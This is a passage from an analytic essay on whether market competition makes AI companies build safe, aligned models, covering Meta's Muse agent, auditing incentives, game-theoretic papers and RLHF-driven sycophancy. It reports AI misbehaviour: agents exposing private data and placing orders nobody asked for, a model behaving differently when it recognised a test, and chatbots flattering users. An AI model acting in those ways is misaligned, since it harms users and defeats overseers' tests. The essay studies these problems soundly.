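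Fortune also suggested that Dario Amodei's constant talk of danger might be part of the problem, because it may feed distrust of AI. A company that advertises its safety has to remind customers of what could go wrong, and some of them may decide to avoid the whole industry. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't identify who made a bad product, the damage falls on every firm in the industry, so each firm has less reason to be careful. This can easily happen with AI, because many businesses build another company's model into their products, and users may not know whose model it is.

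Zuckerberg's own example is Meta's decision to hold back Muse, its personal agent. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Paul that Meta put off the release in April 2026 to make the agent more secure, then launched it on 8 September. Each person's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, and people choose which of their apps it may connect to. A separate agent monitors what Muse plans to do and sometimes makes it ask for permission. Shah said the extra work had let Meta "hit the minimum bar we needed to" before releasing it.

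The delay is evidence for the modest version of the market argument. Meta held back the centrepiece of its AI plans for about five months, and a careless launch could have put people off trusting an agent with their email and payments. But the delay doesn't show that customers were the reason, because Zuckerberg had also named legal liability as an incentive. It also doesn't show that Meta's safety standard was high. Around the time of the launch, an employee reported that an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party had got round its safeguards and exposed someone's private photos. Another employee had found the agent very useful on a three-week honeymoon.

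In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. More than a quarter of users were shopping with it, and their average purchase was over $200. Many buyers trusted it with their money before anyone could have had long experience of how it behaved.

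### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 one of the world's largest customers asked for a product with fewer limits. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). This went well beyond switching suppliers, because the label also discourages military contractors from using the company.

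The courts have disagreed about it. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company needs some of that ability to correct a model's faults after selling it, so some customers can be reassured by a feature that alarms others.

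Some consumers took Anthropic's side. In the days after the quarrel became public, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some people announced that they were leaving ChatGPT. The limits on use that lost Anthropic one customer therefore attracted others. But a chart of free downloads doesn't measure how many people keep using an app or pay for it, and the public fight with the government also brought Anthropic a lot of free publicity. Meta says Muse was first in the App Store on almost every day of its first six weeks, although Meta's own staff had reported serious flaws in it.

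The episode also differs from an ordinary test of product safety because people who downloaded Claude in protest were responding to Anthropic's public position and did not need to examine the model. The reputation condition is about faults that a company would prefer to hide, which are much harder for the public to punish.

### Faults that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows, using the example of used cars, how hidden quality can prevent trade. A lemon is a car with faults that only its owner knows about. Suppose owners value their cars at anything between nothing and $2,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Everybody would gain if all the cars changed hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so there is only one price. If it is $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $1,000.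 Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price falls to $600, the cars on offer are worth only $450 on average to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers than they cost, so none are sold.

A careful AI company is like the owner of a good car, because it has spent money on something that buyers can't see and won't pay extra for. Reputation can solve this problem if buyers discover the quality later and remember who sold them what, but for some goods they never discover it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) uses the example of repairs. If a mechanic replaces a part that was working, the car runs properly afterwards and the owner is satisfied. Economists call such goods credence goods, because buyers have to take the seller's word about them even after using them.

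Safety is often hard to judge even after purchase, and Shapiro gave safety features as his example of such qualities. Most people never find out how well their car would have protected them in a crash. If buyers can never discover a fault, d is zero in the reputation condition, and no premium is large enough to keep the seller honest.

Even if discovery is certain, delay raises the premium needed to keep a company honest. Suppose a company saves 20 a year by cheating until buyers find out, and interest is 10%. If buyers find out after five years, the company needs a premium of more than 12 to stay honest. If they find out after one year, a premium of 2 is enough. Some faults in an AI system may stay hidden until the system gets new powers or an unusual emergency occurs.

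Buyers also blame sellers who have done nothing wrong. Rogerson (1980), in *Reputation and product quality*, studied a market in which buyers can misjudge a product even after using it. Such mistakes weaken the incentive to be careful if a careful company may lose its reputation anyway. If customers wrongly desert a careful seller in one year out of 20, the chance of catching a careless one in the first example has to rise from 20% to 35% for care to remain profitable. An AI company may lose customers this way when its model rightly refuses a dangerous request and the user mistakes the refusal for a defect.

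Complaints by Meta's own employees show how hard it can be to judge an AI agent from the outside. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), one employee used Muse for news about tides and fishing weather. One day it also gave him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the accounts were somebody else's. Other employees received messages about childcare they hadn't asked for and orders they hadn't placed.

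The man could see that something was wrong, but he couldn't tell what. Muse might have mixed up two people's conversations, which would be a serious breach of privacy, or it might have made the figures up, as it had with some information about purchases. If the balances were real, Muse had violated the privacy of a stranger who had no way of knowing and might have been a happy customer.

Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She was sure she hadn't given Muse access to other apps. A colleague had discovered that Muse could read notifications by default on Android phones. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from a program that can read the notification when it arrives. The employees could discuss what they noticed on an internal forum, while an ordinary user might have had to work it out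 alone.

*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta called the cases isolated incidents. That may be true, since even a very reliable product will produce some strange results when millions of people use it. Users can't check, because they don't have records showing how common the problem is. The reports appeared in November, after Meta had announced its figures for the first six weeks, so those figures don't show whether customers would leave once they knew about the problem.

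### Rewarding the appearance of alignment

Some of Aschenbrenner's readers accepted many of his points but objected that commercial pressure pushes companies to make a system *appear* to do what users want, which is different from making one that really does so and will keep doing so as it becomes more powerful. A company will work hard to avoid an embarrassment like Bing's chatbot, which threatened some users after Microsoft released it in 2023. It has much less commercial reason to study whether a model might behave well only while people are watching, because such a model could sell just as well as an honest one.

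Ordinary product improvement can make this worse. As the company fixes the faults customers complain about, a growing share of the remaining faults are ones customers don't notice, so fewer complaints are weak evidence that the hidden faults are disappearing too. Training on people's ratings has a similar limit, since raters can mark down only what they can see, and users often rate flattery highly.

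Defenders of the market argument can reply that few faults stay hidden for ever. A model with bad aims might well act on them clumsily before it became good at concealing them, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has strong reason to investigate. This is a fair point about faults that give small warnings, but it helps less if the first unmistakable sign is a disaster. A bad reputation hurts a seller by reducing its future sales, and the owners can't lose more than the whole company, however many people it harms. They might accept a small chance of such a disaster for the profits in the meantime.

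Even a company that tests its model carefully may get misleading results. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a follow-up check on the company's tests of Muse Spark, one of its AI models. In 3 of 20 evaluations, Meta found evidence that the model had behaved differently, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model. But a safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards, and a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether it does.

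Volkswagen created the same problem on purpose when it sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Drivers had little reason to complain, because the cars performed well. The deception came to light after researchers measured emissions from some of the cars while driving them on the road.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

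Like Volkswagen's customers, AI companies' customers need someone else to check the product. An outside auditor, of the kind Zuckerberg and Verdon both welcome, can make problems more likely to be found without each buyer having to become an expert. Whether this works depends on what the auditor gains by telling the truth.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings could expect the plant to hire somebody else next time, so auditors had reason to protect a reputation for leniency.

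The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed the rules for them. They assigned an auditor at random to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the independent checks found 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every plant they reported was a real offender, an offender had only about a 12% chance of being reported. A seller with a premium of 10 and a saving of 20 would cheat at those odds.

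Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another). The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. The reports also went to a regulator that could order a plant to close or have its utilities cut off, which gave the plants a strong reason to care about them. A bad report that only customers read might have had less effect.

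Some AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, they will face the same problem Gujarat had under its old rules. Instead, a common fund could pay the auditors, and someone other than the company could assign them. Repeat checks would need more thought than they did in Gujarat, because an AI model, unlike a factory chimney, may recognise a test. In Meta's check of Muse Spark, the affected evaluations were mostly outside ones with publicly available materials, and Meta thought this might have contributed. An auditor repeating a company's safety tests would therefore need some unpublished questions.

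## Models in which rivalry produces alignment

In the reputation models, each company stays honest to protect its own future sales, and rivals mainly make this harder by pushing prices down. Rivals are more useful in two more recent models. In one, companies that would each like to mislead a user have to tell her the truth, because otherwise a rival could win her business by doing so. In the other, firms that build products on the same AI model compete for customers and so spend more on safety than would be best for them as a group.

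### One user and several biased advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user, Alice, who has to make a decision and can consult AI models from several companies. The best action *a* depends on a fact *y* that she doesn't know, such as which illness a patient has. Her utility function, u(a, y), measures how well each action turns out for her. Each company *i* has its own utility function, U_i(a, y), so it cares about what Alice does but need not share her interests.

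The game runs as follows.

1. All the companies decide at the same time how their models will converse. They can't change this later, just as a company can't quickly retrain a model it has released.
2. Alice learns how each model behaves and decides how to use it.
3. Chance settles the fact *y*, and Alice and the models each receive some evidence about it.
4. Alice talks to the models and acts, and everybody receives a payoff.

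In the version closest to a real market, Alice tries all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best on average.

The central assumption is "approximate market alignment". It requires weights w₁, …, w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and every fact y

A mix of the companies' interests in fixed proportions approximates Alice's interests, with an error of at most ε.

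The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies sponsor. Suppose half the patients need drug A and the other half need drug B. The right drug is worth 10 points to the doctor and the wrong one nothing. Each company values the patient's recovery as much as she does, but it also gains 6 points when she prescribes its own drug and loses 6 when she prescribes its rival's.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the companies |
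|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| A | B | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | B | 10 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| B | A | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Company A always prefers drug A, even for patients who need B, and company B always prefers drug B. But the two biases cancel out, so the companies' average payoff equals the doctor's in every row. The condition holds exactly, with weights of one half and ε = 0.

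Suppose both models recommend their sponsor's drug whatever the symptoms. The doctor learns nothing and prescribes A, the drug she is used to. On average she scores 5, company A scores 11 and company B scores −1. If company B releases a model that gives honest advice, the doctor switches to it, and both her average and company B's rise to 10. Company A loses a point but can't stop her. Subtler deception fails for the same reason. Compared with honest advice, each wrong prescription lowers one company's score by 22 points and raises the other's by only 2, so at least one of them gains by offering honest advice.

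In the model, companies want influence over what the doctor does, and company B takes that influence away from its rival by giving her honest advice. This works even if company B earns nothing from her business. The market argument instead relies on companies wanting customers' money.

### What the theorems guarantee

The general result concerns Nash equilibria, which are situations where no company can gain by changing only its own model. Let U* be what Alice would get from a single model that was perfectly aligned with her. In every equilibrium of the game in which she picks one model,

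Alice's expected utility ≥ U* − 2ε

To see why, suppose Alice would gain more than 2ε from the model that is ideal for her. Any company could win her by offering that model. In an equilibrium no company would gain by doing this, so no weighted average of the companies' payoffs would rise either. But one such average is within ε of Alice's payoff both before and after the change, so it would have to rise when hers rose by more than 2ε, which is a contradiction.

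The same bound holds when Alice consults all the models before each decision, provided that a perfectly aligned model could have taught her which action was best. Collina and colleagues also prove a bound for an Alice who reports her beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions, but not always the best one. This guarantee is weaker because it is reduced to account for her mistakes and for what she fails to learn in conversation.

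The allowance for what she fails to learn shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With only two possible actions, the paper's formulas require about 120 trillion rounds to ensure a 95% probability that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case figure, so actual conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

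Opposite biases do not help Alice unless the companies also respond to each other. An appendix to the paper shows this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor calls everybody guilty. The defence lawyer calls all the innocent defendants innocent, and half the guilty ones too. Half the defendants the defence lawyer calls innocent are therefore guilty, but the judge can't tell which, and she acquits when the odds are even. She averages 5/3 points, the same as if she had convicted everybody without listening to either lawyer.

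Each lawyer has chosen the strategy that would work best if no other lawyer faced the judge. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so if they took each other into account, the theorem would apply and she would learn the truth. Zuckerberg's courtroom example also depends on this assumption.

### When the companies share a bias

The result changes if all the companies are biased in the same direction. Suppose a student asks an AI model whether her essay needs another evening's work with the model's help. Six in ten essays do. The right decision is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. Two companies value her success as she does, but each also gains 12 points whenever she keeps working with the model, because both benefit when people use AI more.

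If the essay is already finished, each company gets 12 points if the student carries on and only 10 if she stops. Every weighted average of the companies' scores is therefore also higher if she carries on, so none matches her preference. The closest one has ε = 6, so the theorem guarantees her only 10 − 12 = −2 points, which is meaningless because she can't score below zero.

In one equilibrium, both models always recommend another evening. The student averages 6 points instead of 10, and neither company has reason to change, because each already gets the most it could. Honest advice from both companies is also an equilibrium, since the student would stop using a model that became dishonest. But each company averages 17.2 points when both are honest and 18 when both mislead her. Adding a hundred companies with the same bias would not remove the bad equilibrium.

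Adding one company that earns money differently could help the student. Suppose it charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing itself, so it loses 12 points when she carries on. On its own, this company would tell her to stop too early. But an equal mixture of its interests and those of a company that wants more use matches hers exactly, so the theorem again guarantees her 10 points.

A shared bias may also be too small to matter. If each company gained only 8 points from extra use, it would prefer that the student stop when her essay was finished, because that would earn it 10 points. Every equilibrium would then give her honest advice, which is much better for her than the 2 points the theorem would guarantee.

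The argument therefore depends on whether real companies' biases cancel. In the doctor's case they cancel because one company's sale is another's loss, but only if the makers of all the relevant drugs take part. Collina and colleagues suggest that biases could also cancel if every company aims at the user's interests and misses at random, since the average of enough models would then be close to those interests. By their formula, 415 models are enough for 10 possible actions, 10 possible facts, an error ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence. But only a few companies make the most capable models, and the models' errors are unlikely to be independent if they are trained on similar text and on ratings from people who share a weakness for flattery.

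### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AI models come closer to people's views than single models do. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the human's. Then they reworded the instructions in 100 ways, each imitating an attempt at alignment that had gone slightly wrong. The best weighted mixture of these imitations had an average squared error about 52% lower than the best single one.

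When the target was film ratings from real people, the improvement was 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. A plain average of the imitations did worse than the best single one. In American opinion surveys, mixtures of up to nine language models matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

These results make the condition more plausible, but a hundred rewordings of one instruction are an easier test than companies with money at stake. The tests also measured average error, while the definition of market alignment limits the largest error. A mixture can match people well on most questions and still be badly wrong on a rare one where a mistake is disastrous.

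The researchers also calculated equilibria for small games with up to six companies. Alice never did worse than the theorem's lower bound and usually did better, and in most cases adding a second company helped her considerably. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help her when the condition failed.

### Users who want different things

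Alice has one set of interests, but an AI company may have a billion users who disagree. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a sequel by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), extends the analysis to many users. If companies can treat users differently, a similar condition, applied to each user separately, ensures that each gets nearly as much as a perfectly aligned model could provide using the information that the relevant companies have in common. If each company must offer everyone the same model, as with one that anyone can download, competition can fail completely.

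Their proof uses a small example, which works with these numbers. One of 11 shares is about to rise, and two companies know which. Each of two investors gets 1 point for buying that share and 0.1 for staying in cash. A blind guess earns 1/11 of a point on average, or about 0.09, so without advice both investors stay in cash. Company 1 gains 1/3 of a point if the first investor buys the right share, and 2/3 if the second stays in cash. Company 2 has the same interests with the investors swapped.

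If company 1 tells everybody the answer, both investors buy the share and company 1's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3. It therefore keeps quiet, and so does company 2, so each investor gets 0.1 points. If the companies could advise people individually, company 1 would tell the first investor and company 2 the second, and each investor would get 1 point.

When everybody uses the same model, a single new user can also make existing users worse off. In another of the paper's examples, a company tells its only user everything until a second user arrives whom it would rather keep ignorant. It then tells neither anything, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. With personal models, the original users keep their guarantee. This supports Zuckerberg's preference for personal agents over one model with a central set of values, as long as people can choose between companies with suitably different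 biases.

### One provider and many competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how much companies spend on safety. It considers one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. Sometimes the chatbot does something unsafe, such as giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these accidents by collecting examples for safety training.

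The game has four stages.

1. The provider chooses how many safety examples, n, to collect.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how many examples of its own, k, to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and their combined output determines prices.

Tsoy solves the stages in reverse order, since at each one the companies think ahead to the next. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

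a + b / N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The rest is the cost of accidents that more training would prevent. It falls as the effective number of examples, N, rises, and β determines how quickly. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own business.

Each firm adds examples until another one would cost more than it saved. If A is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one and λ is the price of an example, the firm aims for

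N = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

It buys whatever the provider's examples leave missing.

### Why rival firms spend more than suits them

Suppose ten agencies compete, their services are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1. Preventable accidents reduce an agency's profit by $40 million divided by N, the number of examples it has, and each example costs $10. An agency then aims for 2,000 examples, because the last one saves the $10 it costs.

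Much of that saving comes at the other agencies' expense, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it expand and take business from its rivals. In this case, Tsoy's formulas imply that 75 cents of every dollar the agency gains comes out of the other nine agencies' profits. If the ten agencies made the decision together, they would count only the remaining quarter, $10 million divided by N. They would settle on 1,000 examples each, and every agency would be $5,000 better off. But any agency could then gain about $10,000 by returning to 2,000, so the agreement would not last unless something enforced it.

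That should benefit their customers. Tsoy also calculates the number of examples that is best for firms and customers together, counting what customers gain from lower prices and greater output. In this case it is about 1,936, very close to what competition produces. But more competition doesn't always improve safety. When there are more agencies, each sells less and can gain less from a safer chatbot, so each aims for fewer examples.

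### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's examples help all ten agencies. Suppose the provider can generate them for 10 cents each, and ρ is one half, so that n of them are worth as much to an agency as √n of its own. The agencies pay flat fees, and bargaining gives the provider half of what each agency saves. The table compares two choices.

| | 62,500 examples | 250,000 examples |
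|---|---|---|
| Cost to the provider | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Examples each agency no longer has to buy | 250 | 500 |
| Saving for all ten agencies, before fees | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Provider's half of the saving | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Provider's net gain | $6,250 | $0 |
| Net gain for everybody | $18,750 | $25,000 |

The provider does best with 62,500 examples, although 250,000 would be best for the industry. The agencies would benefit if they jointly paid the provider to collect more, but each bargains alone, and no agency wants to pay for the savings of the other nine. If they paid by the amount of text processed instead of a flat fee, the provider would capture less of the benefit and collect only about 41,000 examples.

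In this case the shortfall wastes money without making the chatbots less safe. The agencies add enough to reach the equivalent of 2,000 examples, whether the provider's contribution is worth 250 or 500 to them. The provider affects the final level of safety only if it contributes so much that the agencies stop adding anything.

The market argument is mainly about rivalry between the companies that make AI models. Tsoy only sketches a market with several such companies, and in that sketch their rivalry lowers fees but does not change investment in safety. The pressure for safety comes from competition among the agencies.

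### What minimum safety rules do

A regulator could set a minimum for the finished chatbots. If it required the equivalent of 1,500 examples, nothing would change, because the agencies already reach 2,000. If it required 3,000, each agency would buy another 1,000 for $10,000, and its preventable accident costs would fall by a third. A much stricter rule could lead agencies to give up the chatbot.

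Rules for the provider work differently. If the regulator made the provider collect 250,000 examples, the agencies would reduce their purchases from 1,750 to 1,500, and the chatbots would be as safe as before. The rule would save the industry money at the provider's expense. To make the chatbots safer, the regulator would have to require more than 4 million examples, which would cost over $400,000, and the provider might leave the market instead.

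Neither rule reduces total investment in safety as long as the companies stay in the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak rule could reduce that investment. These results assume perfect enforcement, including audits and fines large enough to make cheating pointless.

Making the provider liable may have less effect than it seems. If a court transfers part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody changes their safety spending. Additional liability gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the AI less profitable, which weakens their incentive to invest. Investment rises if training can prevent most of these accidents.

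### Dangers and people outside the models

Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firms money. If three quarters of the cost fell on people who could not claim it back, an agency in the example would aim for 1,000 safety examples instead of 2,000. If all of the cost fell on them, the agency would buy none. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data.

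In the first model, Alice knows how well each AI will serve her on average, which buyers of AI find hard to judge. The AIs also only give advice, and Alice takes every action herself. An agent that spends her money or edits her files can do harm without first persuading her of anything. Neither paper models an advantage for the company that releases its product first, though that advantage is the central concern in models of development races.

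Only Alice and the companies have payoffs in the first model. A company may care about other people, but this counts as misalignment under the theorem whenever it conflicts with what Alice wants. Suppose Alice is planning a fraud. Nine companies want her to fail, and a tenth wants whatever she wants. The condition then holds exactly, with all the weight on the tenth company, and in every equilibrium Alice gets advice as useful as a perfectly obedient model could give her.

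## Flattery as something users reward

Alice, the user in Collina and colleagues' model, knows how well each AI serves her and chooses on that basis. Real users choose the AI whose answers they like. Those are often the answers that serve them well, but people also like to hear that they are right. An AI is sycophantic if it agrees with, validates or flatters a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. If users reward this, companies can sell more by supplying it, and training new models on people's reactions to old ones reinforces it.

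### How ratings produce agreement

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that antibiotics will cure his cold and asks how to get some. The chatbot can go along with this or explain that antibiotics do nothing against the viruses that cause colds. A rater who shares the mistake or finds the correction irritating will prefer the first answer.

In preference training, the scoring model learns to give higher scores to answers that share the traits of the preferred ones. Those traits may include accuracy, clarity or agreement with the user. If they include agreement, the chatbot starts to agree with people and with claims that the raters never saw.

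Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose the chatbot originally goes along with mistakes like this 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer then scores about 0.2 points more than the correction. In the standard mathematical description of preference training, the odds that the chatbot agrees become

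new odds = old odds × e^(β × difference in score)

where β is larger the less the company penalises the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot goes along with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, training at a strength of 10 would reduce the 20% to about 3%. The same method can make a chatbot more honest or less, depending on which answers people prefer.

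Shapira and colleagues (2026) analyse the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises their result: whether training increases or decreases agreement depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned score across the original model's answers. Roughly, training increases agreement if agreeable answers score higher on average than the others. Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to find the model closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among those no more sycophantic than the original. In the example, this would hold the rate at 20%. But raters would like the resulting model slightly less, so a company that competes for good ratings has a reason not to use it.

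### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the model's memory of its users and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

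A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the combined signals score an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. Any single change leaves the honest answer 0.6 ahead, and any two leave it 0.2 ahead. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

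Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites four employees as saying that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

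OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company had good figures in favor of the update and a few people's impressions against it, and it released the update.

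Users quickly noticed the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

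The episode gives the market argument some support, since customers complained and a large company reversed its decision within days. But customers' reactions had also been the main reason for the release. The A/B test recorded how people responded to the answers they received, and people may enjoy a compliment but object when they learn that everybody gets the same one. Critics on social media could compare many examples and make fun of the pattern.

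OpenAI's correction was also incomplete. It restored a version from March that Altman had described as too sycophantic as well. OpenAI didn't introduce a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5 was safer, but some users complained that it was cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that users weren't connecting with it.

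User ratings were important to GPT-4o's success from the start. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Versions that relied heavily on this training scored little better on internal science or reasoning tests, but users liked them, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some employees had warned against overdoing it. OpenAI still saw user signals as a way to compete after learning what could go wrong with them. In December 2025, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the same report, reposted by Low (2025).

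### Where sycophancy enters

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation the GPT-4o episode suggests, that people simply prefer flattery and models learn it from them. The researchers, most of them at Meta, pointed out that agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. They built an automated grader that first judges whether a user's claim deserves agreement and then how far an answer agrees with it. The grader matched human judgments in about 92% of cases.

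They applied it to three collections of people's choices between AI answers. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic, and Chatbot Arena comes from a public website where people compare models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and is meant to capture a range of values.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the user | Real users of the site | Annotators in five countries |
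| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead of the more agreeable answer | 10.6 points | 8.6 points | 1.5 points |
| The same lead when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships | 3.4 points | 23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement, which counts against the idea that raters generally want flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the collection most like a market because people judge answers for themselves, people strongly preferred agreement when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The preference was about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred answers that did not endorse invalid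 claims of this kind. A company can therefore change what its model learns by changing which people it asks to judge answers and how it asks them.

If most users in the data are right, a scoring model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so they can't say how often this happens.

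The researchers did find that companies can introduce sycophancy without any feedback from customers. Many companies train models using scores that another AI gives their answers according to written criteria. The researchers chose 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, and had an AI write criteria for each. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After training on such criteria, a small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values and 37.9% when they were neutral. The difference between the opposing criteria grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to almost 3 after 1,000. When the researchers picked 20 values at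 random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

Personalisation had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models a question that invited undeserved agreement, either by itself or after a paragraph describing the user. The description increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in real use. They still suggest a problem with Zuckerberg's plan to give everybody an agent that knows them well and shares their values, since knowing a user seems to make an AI less likely to contradict them.

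The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% without any profile. Engineers evidently know how to build a model that rarely flatters people on such questions, but customers have not forced the models that flatter more often off the market.

### Advice about quarrels

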